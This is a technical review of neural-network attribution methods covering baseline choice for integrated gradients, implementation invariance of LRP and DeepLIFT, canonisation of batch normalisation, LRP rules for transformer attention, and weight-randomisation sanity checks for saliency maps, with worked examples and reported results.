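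With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why the Earth is above freezing point, which is largely because the tropics are warm. With the 1850–1880 baseline, they explain recent warming, and the Himalayas become important, although they hardly matter with the zero baseline. With the 2025 baseline, the map surprisingly did not highlight that year's strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore this fluctuation.

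Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so here the baseline mattered much more than the method. This may not hold for other models, because the network had only 13 hidden neurons and Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as nearly linear. Higgs and colleagues note that integrated gradients and Shapley values can diverge when features interact strongly.

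Higgs and colleagues' experiment on the Lorenz-63 system shows how zero can be an unsuitable baseline. In the system's original coordinates, gradient × input explains departures from zero, a state that the system never visits in the long run.

They also compared methods with an implicit zero baseline and methods with an explicit baseline against reference attributions from the equations. Except for LRP with the z+ rule, the sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own group, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's. The signs agreed better, matching in 65% to 76% of cases even across groups. These figures do not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the methods with an explicit baseline also take account of points between the baseline and the input.

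### A defect or a choice?

The main objection to baselines is that users may not know which one was used. Mamalakis and colleagues write that methods often set the baseline "without the user being aware of that choice", and that geoscience papers typically don't discuss it. A reader may then take a map as the explanation of a prediction, when it explains the prediction only relative to one of many possible baselines. Researchers who compare two methods with different baselines may also mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between the methods.

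Mamalakis and colleagues nevertheless regard this dependence on the baseline as useful. Someone who asks why 2022 was warm usually means warm compared with another period, such as the nineteenth century, and the baseline makes that comparison part of the calculation. Higgs and colleagues add that an implicit baseline is easier to overlook than an explicit one. They recommend that researchers derive the baseline from the scientific question and report it with every attribution. On this view, integrated gradients with a fixed zero baseline fails the constant-shift test because the user chose the wrong baseline, not because the method is flawed.

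This defence works well if the user can name the comparison they want before seeing any maps. It is less convincing for photographs, because users rarely want to compare a picture of a boat with a solid black image. A user with no comparison in mind can try several baselines and keep the map that looks best.

For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues argue that one baseline should be enough if it contains no information and makes all classes equally likely. But more than one baseline can give a neutral output. In the dark-mark example, the black, white and grey baselines all give an output of zero but produce three different maps.

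### Can an algorithm choose the baseline?

Several recent methods try to take the decision away from the user. Morasso and colleagues define the best baseline for a two-class model as the nearest point on the decision boundary that also lies within the range of the data. Their algorithm searches for it as follows:

1. Start at the input to be explained.
2. Pick a random example of the class that the model currently considers less likely, and move towards it. The further the probability is from 0.5, the larger the step.
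3. Repeat until the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5.
4. Collect many such points and use the one closest to the input.

They tested it only on synthetic data, including artificial brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. In two dimensions, the points their method found matched the boundary that an exact method computed. The chosen baselines also gave only positive scores, while distant ones gave both positive and negative scores.

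Positive scores are weak evidence that the baseline is good, because a straight boundary guarantees them. For instance, the root point of LRP's w² rule is the nearest point with zero output. It gives the example neuron's second input a positive score even though raising that input lowers the output.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, use several baselines and weight them differently for each image. The baselines are black, white, two colours taken from the image and two samples of random noise. For each baseline, they compute an attribution map and count how many of its top pixels they must mask to halve the model's output. A baseline that needs fewer pixels gets a larger weight.

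Giving more weight to baselines whose maps do well at masking improved the deletion score by 19% to 36% over equal weights on seven image networks, but took about 5.7 times as long. The improvement is partly circular, because the deletion test also measures how well maps do at masking. The maps also overlapped more with human outlines of the objects, by 6% to 19%. That result is less circular, but it assumes that the networks relied on the objects rather than the background. The weights also change from image to image, so users can no longer say in general what the attribution scores are relative to.

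In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify a neutral prediction instead of a neutral image. Their method changes the image in small steps until the network assigns about the same probability to every class, and adds up the gradients along the way. They compared it with ten other methods on six image networks.

It did best on a test that adds pixels back to a degraded image and checks whether the sizes of the scores, as well as their order, match the rise in confidence. On this test it had the highest average of the eleven methods for five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients. On ordinary deletion and insertion tests, a method that integrates along a path of increasingly blurred images did better. Martino and Tschiatschek note that these tests also used blur to remove pixels, which may have favoured that method.

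Many images can produce a neutral prediction, and the search settings, such as the step size and a penalty that keeps the image smooth, determine which one the method finds. Without the smoothness terms, the method scored worse on most of the tests, so part of its advantage comes from using smooth images rather than from the neutral prediction.

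## Do two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation?

Attribution scores can depend on a network's internal wiring as well as on the reference point, even when the wiring doesn't affect any output. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and implementation invariance requires identical scores for such networks. Most LRP rules fail this requirement, both on specially constructed examples and on standard parts of image classifiers and transformers.

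### Two networks that always agree

The original counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues consists of two small networks with the same two inputs:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the input to the outer ReLU is $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ in both networks. If $x_1$ is below 1, that input is zero or negative in both, so both output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. At $(3, 1)$ each outputs 1, but some methods give different explanations of this output for the two networks.

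| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), zero baseline | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, relevance divided among the inputs alone | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, biases take a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| z+ rule, inputs alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The two networks subtract the 1 in different places. In $f$, the subtraction happens in the last neuron, which combines both inputs. Between the baseline and the input, that neuron's weighted sum rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ for both inputs. In $g$, the subtraction happens earlier, in a neuron that receives only $x_1$. The slope there is ⅔, which reduces only the score of $x_1$.

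LRP-0 also explains the two networks differently, for a related reason. In $f$, the last neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the inputs, which sum to 2, and the rule halves them to match the output of 1. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, which already sum to 1. If the biases receive a share of the relevance, LRP-0 equals gradient × input in both networks, and the explanations match. So this counterexample depends on how an implementation handles biases, which descriptions of LRP often leave out.

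### Why integrated gradients passes

A gradient depends only on the function a network computes. Backpropagation calculates it through the hidden layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same result for any correct way of splitting the function into steps. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points that don't depend on the network's wiring, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. The same is true of this calculation along any other path that depends only on the function.

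LRP and DeepLIFT instead multiply slopes measured over large steps. Sundararajan and colleagues call these slopes discrete gradients and attribute the failure to the chain rule, which does not hold for them in general. The rule still holds along a chain of neurons with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel, but it fails where a neuron has several inputs, because the slope there depends on how much all of them changed.

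Guided Backpropagation fails too, although it resembles a gradient. In network $f$, it gives $x_2$ a score of zero because the backward signal at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is negative and the method discards it. A single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, computes the same function for non-negative inputs, but there the method gives $x_2$ a score of −1.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual argument for requiring networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, which is that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores meet this requirement because they use only the model's outputs. But methods that meet it can still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$ and Shapley values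 give $(0.5, 0.5)$. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The axiom also covers fewer cases than its name suggests, because it applies only to networks that agree on every input, including inputs that never occur. Two classifiers could agree on every real photograph but differ on the blends of a photograph and a black image that integrated gradients evaluates. Their attribution maps could then differ without violating the axiom.

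### Are the standard LRP rules invariant for some networks?

Surveys disagree about whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists it as violating the property and attributes this to its custom propagation rules. Sarpong and Commey describe LRP as invariant for the standard rules on specific families of architectures, and they add in their appendix the condition that the network has no biases.

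In ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 reduces to gradient × input, and so does LRP-ε when ε is negligible. Two such networks that compute the same function therefore get the same explanation, because they have the same gradient. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline also reduces to gradient × input in these networks.

This does not hold for the z+ rule, which is also standard. The three networks in this table have no biases, and all of them compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. The scores are for the input $(3, 2)$.

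| Network | LRP-0 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| $\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\big]$ | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |

In the last network, one hidden neuron holds $x_2 = 2$ and the other holds 1, the amount by which the first input exceeds $x_2$. The z+ rule passes the 2 to the second input and the 1 to the first, so the smaller input gets most of the credit for the maximum. LRP-0 also passes on negative contributions, which cancel the difference.

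The z+ rule's continuity on this function therefore depends on the network as well as the rule. Montavon and colleagues presented that continuity as an advantage over the gradient. At a tie, the symmetric network in the middle row splits the credit equally, while the network in the top row gives all of it to $x_1$.

### Folding away batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, all four numbers are fixed. The layer is then an ordinary linear step, and a programmer can merge it with a neighbouring layer. If a linear layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the normalisation after it has mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, scale $s$ and shift $t$, the merged layer has

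$$w' = \frac{s\,w}{\sigma}, \qquad b' = \frac{s\,(b - \mu)}{\sigma} + t.$$

Merging a normalisation layer into the next layer leaves every output the same but can change the LRP map. Suppose a normalisation layer subtracts 1 from each input, and a neuron then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 - n_2 + 1)$ from the results $n_1$ and $n_2$. Merging the two gives the example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 2)$, LRP-0 gives the merged version scores of $(6, -2)$. The unmerged version gets $(4, -1)$ if the program passes relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged and assigns the bias its share of the relevance. These scores match those after the constant shift in the input-invariance test, because the normalisation layer performs the same shift inside the network.

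Under the z+ rule, merging the scale into the linear layer can move all the relevance from one input to the other. If the layer computes $-2x_1 + x_2$ and the learned scale after it is −1, the output at $(3, 2)$ is again 4. Bypassing the scale gives relevances of $(0, 4)$, because only $x_2$ has a positive weight. Merging first changes the weights to 2 and −1, so the relevances become $(4, 0)$.

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging batch normalisation layers with the earlier practice of bypassing them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained a network with seven convolutional layers to 93.8% accuracy. After merging, the maps showed more contrast between the object and its background, especially when the background was not uniform. For convolutional networks on handwritten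 digits, the difference was slight. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the maps highlighted the centre of every image with or without merging, and Guillemot and colleagues considered them unusable.

They judged the maps by eye and expected a good map to show what a person would look at, which may not be what the network relied on. The experiment therefore shows that merging changes the maps, but it is weak evidence that merging improves them.

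#### Measuring the repair

Researchers now call the repair canonisation. Before explaining a network, they rewrite it in a standard form that computes the same function without the problematic layers. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of canonisation on four pretrained image classifiers, using 50 ImageNet classes. They tested only propagation methods, citing Motzkus and colleagues (2022) as showing that canonisation does not affect gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

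VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet apply batch normalisation directly after a linear layer, so the formula above is enough. DenseNet is harder, because a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues changed the ReLU's threshold so that the normalisation could come after it, then merged the normalisation with the linear layer.

The table shows deletion test scores before and after canonisation. The test blurred image regions in order of relevance, and higher scores are better. The last column gives scores for a common mixture of LRP-ε and the z+ rule.

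| Network | z+ rule | αβ rule, α = 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

The effect ranges from no change on ResNet-18 to a doubled score on DenseNet-121. The score clearly fell only for the αβ rule on EfficientNet-B0, which Pahde and colleagues take as a sign that the rule suits that network poorly. The share of relevance inside a box around the object rose in ten of the twelve cases. DenseNet maps became much more stable under small changes to the input, while most of the other maps became slightly less stable.

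This comparison is cleaner than most deletion tests because the two versions of a network give the same output for every blurred image, so any difference in the score must come from the map. For DenseNet-121, all three methods ranked the regions worse with the network's original wiring than with the alternative.

Canonisation also affects the choice of rule. Pahde and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of γ values on VGG-13, with and without canonisation, and found that canonisation strongly affected which γ value in the lowest layers scored best on the deletion test. Anyone who tunes LRP before merging a network's layers may therefore have to retune it afterwards.

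Canonisation does not make LRP implementation invariant. It ensures that networks differing only in how they arrange their normalisation get the same map, but the three networks for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ have no normalisation layers, so it would leave them unchanged. It also doesn't carry over directly to transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the kind of merging used by Guillemot's group and later by Yeom and colleagues (2021) does not address the rules for attention. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which computes its averages afresh for every input and so has no fixed numbers to merge.

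### How LRP handles attention

A transformer represents each word or image patch, called a token, as a vector. An attention layer lets the tokens exchange information. It computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each query is compared with every key, which gives one number per pair of tokens. The softmax function turns a token's numbers into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output for that token is the average of all the values with these weights.

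LRP's original rules divide relevance among terms that a neuron adds together. Here, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. You and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with this:

- **CP-LRP** treats the attention weights as constants. The product $AV$ is then an ordinary linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the values. The AH rule in the single-cell study of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues takes the same approach.
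- **AttnLRP** gives half the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It passes the second half back through the softmax and divides it equally between queries and keys.

Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is $3 + 2 = 5$. If the output has a relevance of 5, CP-LRP gives the two values 3 and 2. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and 1, and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights.

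For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, as in deep Taylor decomposition. If $Z_i$ is the number that enters the softmax for token $i$, $A_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, then $Z_i$ receives

$$Z_i \Big( R_i - A_i \sum_{i'} R_{i'} \Big).$$

The argument for AttnLRP is that a token can matter by directing attention. For example, a word might contribute nothing through its own value but cause the network to attend to another word, and CP-LRP would give it no relevance for doing so. According to You and colleagues, AttnLRP's developers criticised CP-LRP on these grounds and reported better results on tests that delete or insert features. In the single-cell study, neither variant consistently did better.

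In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) tested AttnLRP on a task where the correct explanation is partly known. They trained a transformer called LaBraM to detect heartbeats in recordings of brain activity, which it did with about 75% accuracy. The heart's electrical signal is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart, and AttnLRP put the relevance on the closest one. However, the maps sometimes had opposite signs in different training runs, although the size of the relevance followed the same pattern. This supports AttnLRP's ability to locate a signal, but a user could not rely on these maps to tell evidence for a heartbeat from evidence against one. A single electrode is also easy to locate, and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues leave a broader comparison of attribution methods on such models to future work.

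Researchers have continued to revise the LRP rules for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks, not in the ordinary layers between them. It describes an identity rule that passes relevance unchanged through the activation functions in those layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) says that explanations of transformers have lacked positional attribution, which concerns the information about each token's position.

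*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient version of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient. The method computes this gradient in one backward pass, changing the local slopes at attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. An unmodified gradient would be the same however the programmer arranged the steps. Changing the slopes removes that guarantee, which helps to explain why invariance fails.

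### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues show with three numbers that AttnLRP's equal split violates implementation invariance. The function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$ equals 24, and a program can compute it in two ways:

1. As $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$. The last multiplication divides the relevance of 24 into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for the product $x_1 x_2$. The earlier multiplication divides that 12 into 6 and 6, so the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$.
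2. As $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Now $x_1$ receives 12 immediately, and the other two share the rest. The scores are $(12, 6, 6)$.

The inputs play the same role in the product, so their scores differ only because of where the brackets are. The effect grows with the number of factors. If a program multiplies ten numbers from left to right, the last one gets half the relevance and each of the first two gets 1/512.

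Methods that depend only on the function treat the three inputs alike. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $(8, 8, 8)$. Leave-one-out gives $(24, 24, 24)$, because setting any one input to zero makes the output zero. Holding the left factor constant, as CP-LRP does, would also give the same result for both bracketings, $(0, 0, 24)$. This is hardly a better explanation, since it assigns nothing to the first two inputs even though the output would be zero if either were zero.

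The same choice of order exists in linear attention, which omits the softmax, because $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and applied them to handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and input as 196 tokens. The networks classified 85% of the digits correctly. The table gives the average correlations between maps, with leave-one-out scores computed by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

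| Method | Between the two versions | With leave-one-out, first version | With leave-one-out, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.79 means the order of multiplication has a visible but limited effect on AttnLRP's maps. Integrated gradients is perfectly consistent, yet its scores tend to be low where the leave-one-out scores are high. A method can therefore be invariant and still agree poorly with the effects of removing features.

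The exact correlations with leave-one-out need some caution because You et al. divided each map by the sum of its scores before comparing it with another. Dividing a map by a negative number reverses the sign of the correlation, while dividing by a positive number has no effect. Both leave-one-out and attribution scores can have negative sums, so this step may have contributed to the −0.37 and to the averages near zero.

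Standard transformers apply a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't regroup them this way. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate the axiom. The experiment proves that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the implementation, but it does not show how much the maps of a typical language model would change.

### Which variant agrees with removing words?

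To study the softmax, You and colleagues compared the two variants on BERT, a 12-layer language model that other developers had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or not. The SST dataset contains short passages from reviews, and the IMDB dataset contains full reviews. The researchers computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time.

They also ran a deletion test in both orders. The last column of the table gives the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. Attention Rollout, one of the comparison methods, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and uses nothing else from the network.

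| Data | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Area between the deletion curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SST | Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | Attention Rollout | 0.04 | 1.47 |
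| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did (0.52 against 0.22). On IMDB, the two were almost equal. You et al. suggest that the gain may be smaller there because features in longer texts are more correlated.

The deletion test results partly conflict with these correlations. On SST, AttnLRP had the slightly larger area. It was better at finding the most relevant words: removing the words it ranked highest lowered the output to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at finding the least relevant words. On IMDB, CP-LRP had the larger area.

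The leave-one-out scores did worse on the deletion test than both LRP variants, and on IMDB their area was less than half as large. Redundancy is a likely reason, since a review that praises a film five times still reads as positive after any one compliment is removed. The IMDB deletion test also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores measured the effect of removing single tokens. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores is therefore not enough to show that a map is wrong.

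You et al. propose two reasons why passing relevance through the softmax might cause errors. If all the softmax inputs are equal, the network spreads its attention evenly by default, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly too, even over tokens that have no effect. If the inputs are large but similar, attention also looks even, but removing one token could change it greatly. A Taylor expansion can miss this change because it uses only the slope at the current point.

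They then replaced AttnLRP with CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, using CP-LRP only in the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out to 0.55, slightly more than using it in every layer did. Using it only in the first six raised the correlation to just 0.29. On IMDB, however, using it only in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, although the area between the deletion curves grew from 6.36 to 6.67. The conclusion that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers is therefore well supported for SST but not for IMDB.

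The comparison also doesn't isolate the softmax. CP-LRP avoids both the softmax rule and the equal split between values and attention weights, so either could be responsible for AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST. You and colleagues acknowledge that the gap combines the two effects. They list several other limitations:

- They studied only a toy function, a simple linear-attention network and BERT.
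- They did not compare all the alternative LRP rules or gradient-based methods.
- Masking a token may produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training, which would distort the leave-one-out scores.
- They do not offer a remedy.

For future work, they suggest a form of canonisation that treats a larger part of the attention block as a single unit. The order of operations inside the unit would then no longer affect the map.

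### May an explanation depend on the mechanism?

Defenders of LRP can reply that it explains how a network arrived at an output, and two networks can arrive at the same output in different ways. Pahde and colleagues describe rule-based methods as explaining predictions "from a message-passing point of view", and message passing depends on the network's structure by design. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) observes that every propagation method has to define how to divide a network into parts and pass scores back through each part.

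The reply is convincing for scores inside the network, but less so for scores on the input features. An engineer asking which hidden neurons carried a signal needs an implementation-specific answer, because an equivalent network may have no corresponding neurons. However, people usually read a heatmap as showing which pixels or words mattered to the output, and equivalent networks respond identically to every change in them.

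A map of the input is also a poor way to report a mechanism. A reader cannot tell from the scores $(6, 6, 12)$ that the program multiplied $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and one who did not know the bracketing would conclude that $x_3$ mattered most. Readers could learn about the mechanism from the difference between two maps only if they already knew the mechanism.

Some of these differences are too trivial to count as different mechanisms. For example, a programmer may reorder a multiplication for speed or merge the normalisation layers before releasing a model. Such details matter more when software applies LRP automatically. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that needs no separate implementation for each architecture, because it follows the graph of operations that the software records while the model runs. This graph includes the order of the multiplications, so a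 rule that splits relevance equally at each one will give different results when the order changes.

How much this matters depends on what a user compares. If they compare LRP maps for different inputs to the same network, using the same rules, the differences must come from the inputs because the implementation is constant, although each map may still be distorted. A user who compares two networks, such as a model before and after its developers optimised it, can't assume that a change in the map reflects a change in what the model relies on. They can avoid this problem by first canonising both networks, where a canonical form exists, or by checking the result with a method that depends only on the function.

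## Does the explanation change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones?

Unlike the invariance tests, a randomisation test requires the map to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two such tests on several popular attribution methods. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps barely changed when random numbers replaced the weights of the layers that determine the class. Other researchers have since run the tests on object detectors and vision transformers, where the outcome often depends on the model and the similarity measure.

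### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight test has two versions:

- **Cascading randomisation** starts with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and works down to the input. The experimenter draws a new map after each step and compares it with the original. By the end, no learned weights remain.
- **Independent randomisation** replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. It shows which layers a method depends on.

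Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, whose top five predictions include the correct class 93.9% of the time. They randomised it in 17 stages, replacing the biases and batch normalisation values as well as the weights. They also tested two networks on handwritten digits, a small convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and a fully connected one with 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

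For the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network on the shuffled labels. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test only on small networks, using the digits and FashionMNIST.

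### How similar are two maps?

Adebayo and colleagues used three kinds of measure. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's score with its rank and correlates the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and no scores are tied, the correlation for $n$ pixels is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

They computed the rank correlation with both the original scores and their absolute values, which can give opposite results. If randomisation flips the sign of every score, the order reverses and the correlation is −1, but the absolute values stay the same, so their correlation is 1.

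The second measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), was designed for comparing images. For a small window that contains scores $a$ in one map and $b$ in the other, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{C_1 + 2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1 + \bar a^2 + \bar b^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(a, b)}{C_2 + \mathrm{var}(a) + \mathrm{var}(b)}.$$

The first fraction compares the average scores, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and equals 1 if they are the same. The second compares the patterns. Its numerator contains the covariance, which is high if the same pixels have high scores in both windows and negative if one map is high where the other is low. Its denominator contains the variances, so a difference in contrast also lowers the result. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero in flat areas. The program moves the window, here 5 × 5 pixels, across the maps and averages the values.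 Identical maps get 1. If one map has exactly half the scores of the other, each fraction is about 0.8 and the SSIM is 0.64, although the rank correlation is still 1.

The third measure compares the outlines in the two maps using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell. "Gradient" here means a change between neighbouring pixels, not the slope of the network's output. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs, because both suit natural images.

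Real maps of 50 photographs were compared with random noise to find out what a low value looks like. For gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

### Which methods passed?

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM weights its feature maps by the gradient of the class score, so randomising the top layer alone changes how the maps are combined.

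Guided Backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test because its maps barely changed when the higher layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM also failed. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation map, which supplies its fine detail. Both methods also failed the label test.

The results are less clear for gradient × input and integrated gradients. As the randomisation moved down through the layers of Inception v3, the bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the maps. The rank correlation of the absolute values, the SSIM and the HOG correlation also stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps had lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the class.

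The input causes this resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, as if these were gradients, and found that the image dominated both products. Suppose half the pixels of an image are black (0) and half are white (1). Multiplying by any gradient leaves the black pixels at zero, so they always rank below the white ones in absolute value. For two independent random gradients, the rank correlation is then about 0.86 for the absolute values and about 0 for the signed scores. Pure noise is therefore too low a baseline for methods that multiply by the input. Researchers still dispute whether the test should use absolute values.

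### What an edge detector has in common with an attribution map

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so its output would be the same whether a network's weights were trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge detector outputs with attribution maps of the same photographs and found some of them very similar. The edges often coincide with the object that the network recognised, so someone who expects the explanation to highlight a bird may take an outline of the bird as confirmation that it does.

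Two small models help explain the resemblance. The first is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so averaging the gradient over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, also gives $w$. With random weights, both maps are white noise, so both methods pass. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $w_i x_i$ for each pixel, which looks like a noisy copy of the image only because the weights are multiplied by the pixel values.

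The second model shows that a plain gradient can also trace edges. It applies one 3 × 3 filter at every position in the image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q \,\in\, \{-1, 0, 1\}} w_{pq}\, a_{i-p,\,j-q},$$

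where $w_{pq}$ is the filter's weight for the pixel $p$ rows and $q$ columns away from its centre. The brightness of the pixel affects this sum only by determining which of the nearby neurons are active. In a uniform area, they are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some may be active and others not, and the gradient changes.

The example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, can serve as a filter for a single row of pixels, with each copy computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$. If the row is 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, only the copy that straddles the edge is inactive, because $2 \cdot 1 - 3 = -1$. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 in both the dark and bright areas, except at the edge, where it is −1 on the last dark pixel and 2 on the first bright one. The filter therefore highlights the edge without any training. Swapping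 the two weights would make it mark changes from bright to dark instead.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they prove it only for one layer. They also point out that the architecture of a random network can by itself be useful for tasks such as removing noise from images. A map that ignores the learned weights may still describe the architecture, but then it is suitable only for questions about the architecture and can't be used to find out why a trained model made a mistake.

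### The error in the Guided Backpropagation results

The original publication reported that Guided Backpropagation was completely unaffected by randomisation. *When Explanations Lie* later traced part of this result to a bug that left the maps for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged even after the layers nearest the input had received random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues published a correction. In the corrected results, Guided Backpropagation is still insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but its map becomes distorted when randomisation reaches the lower ones. The map looks much like the input image even when every layer is randomised. They concluded that their overall findings stood.

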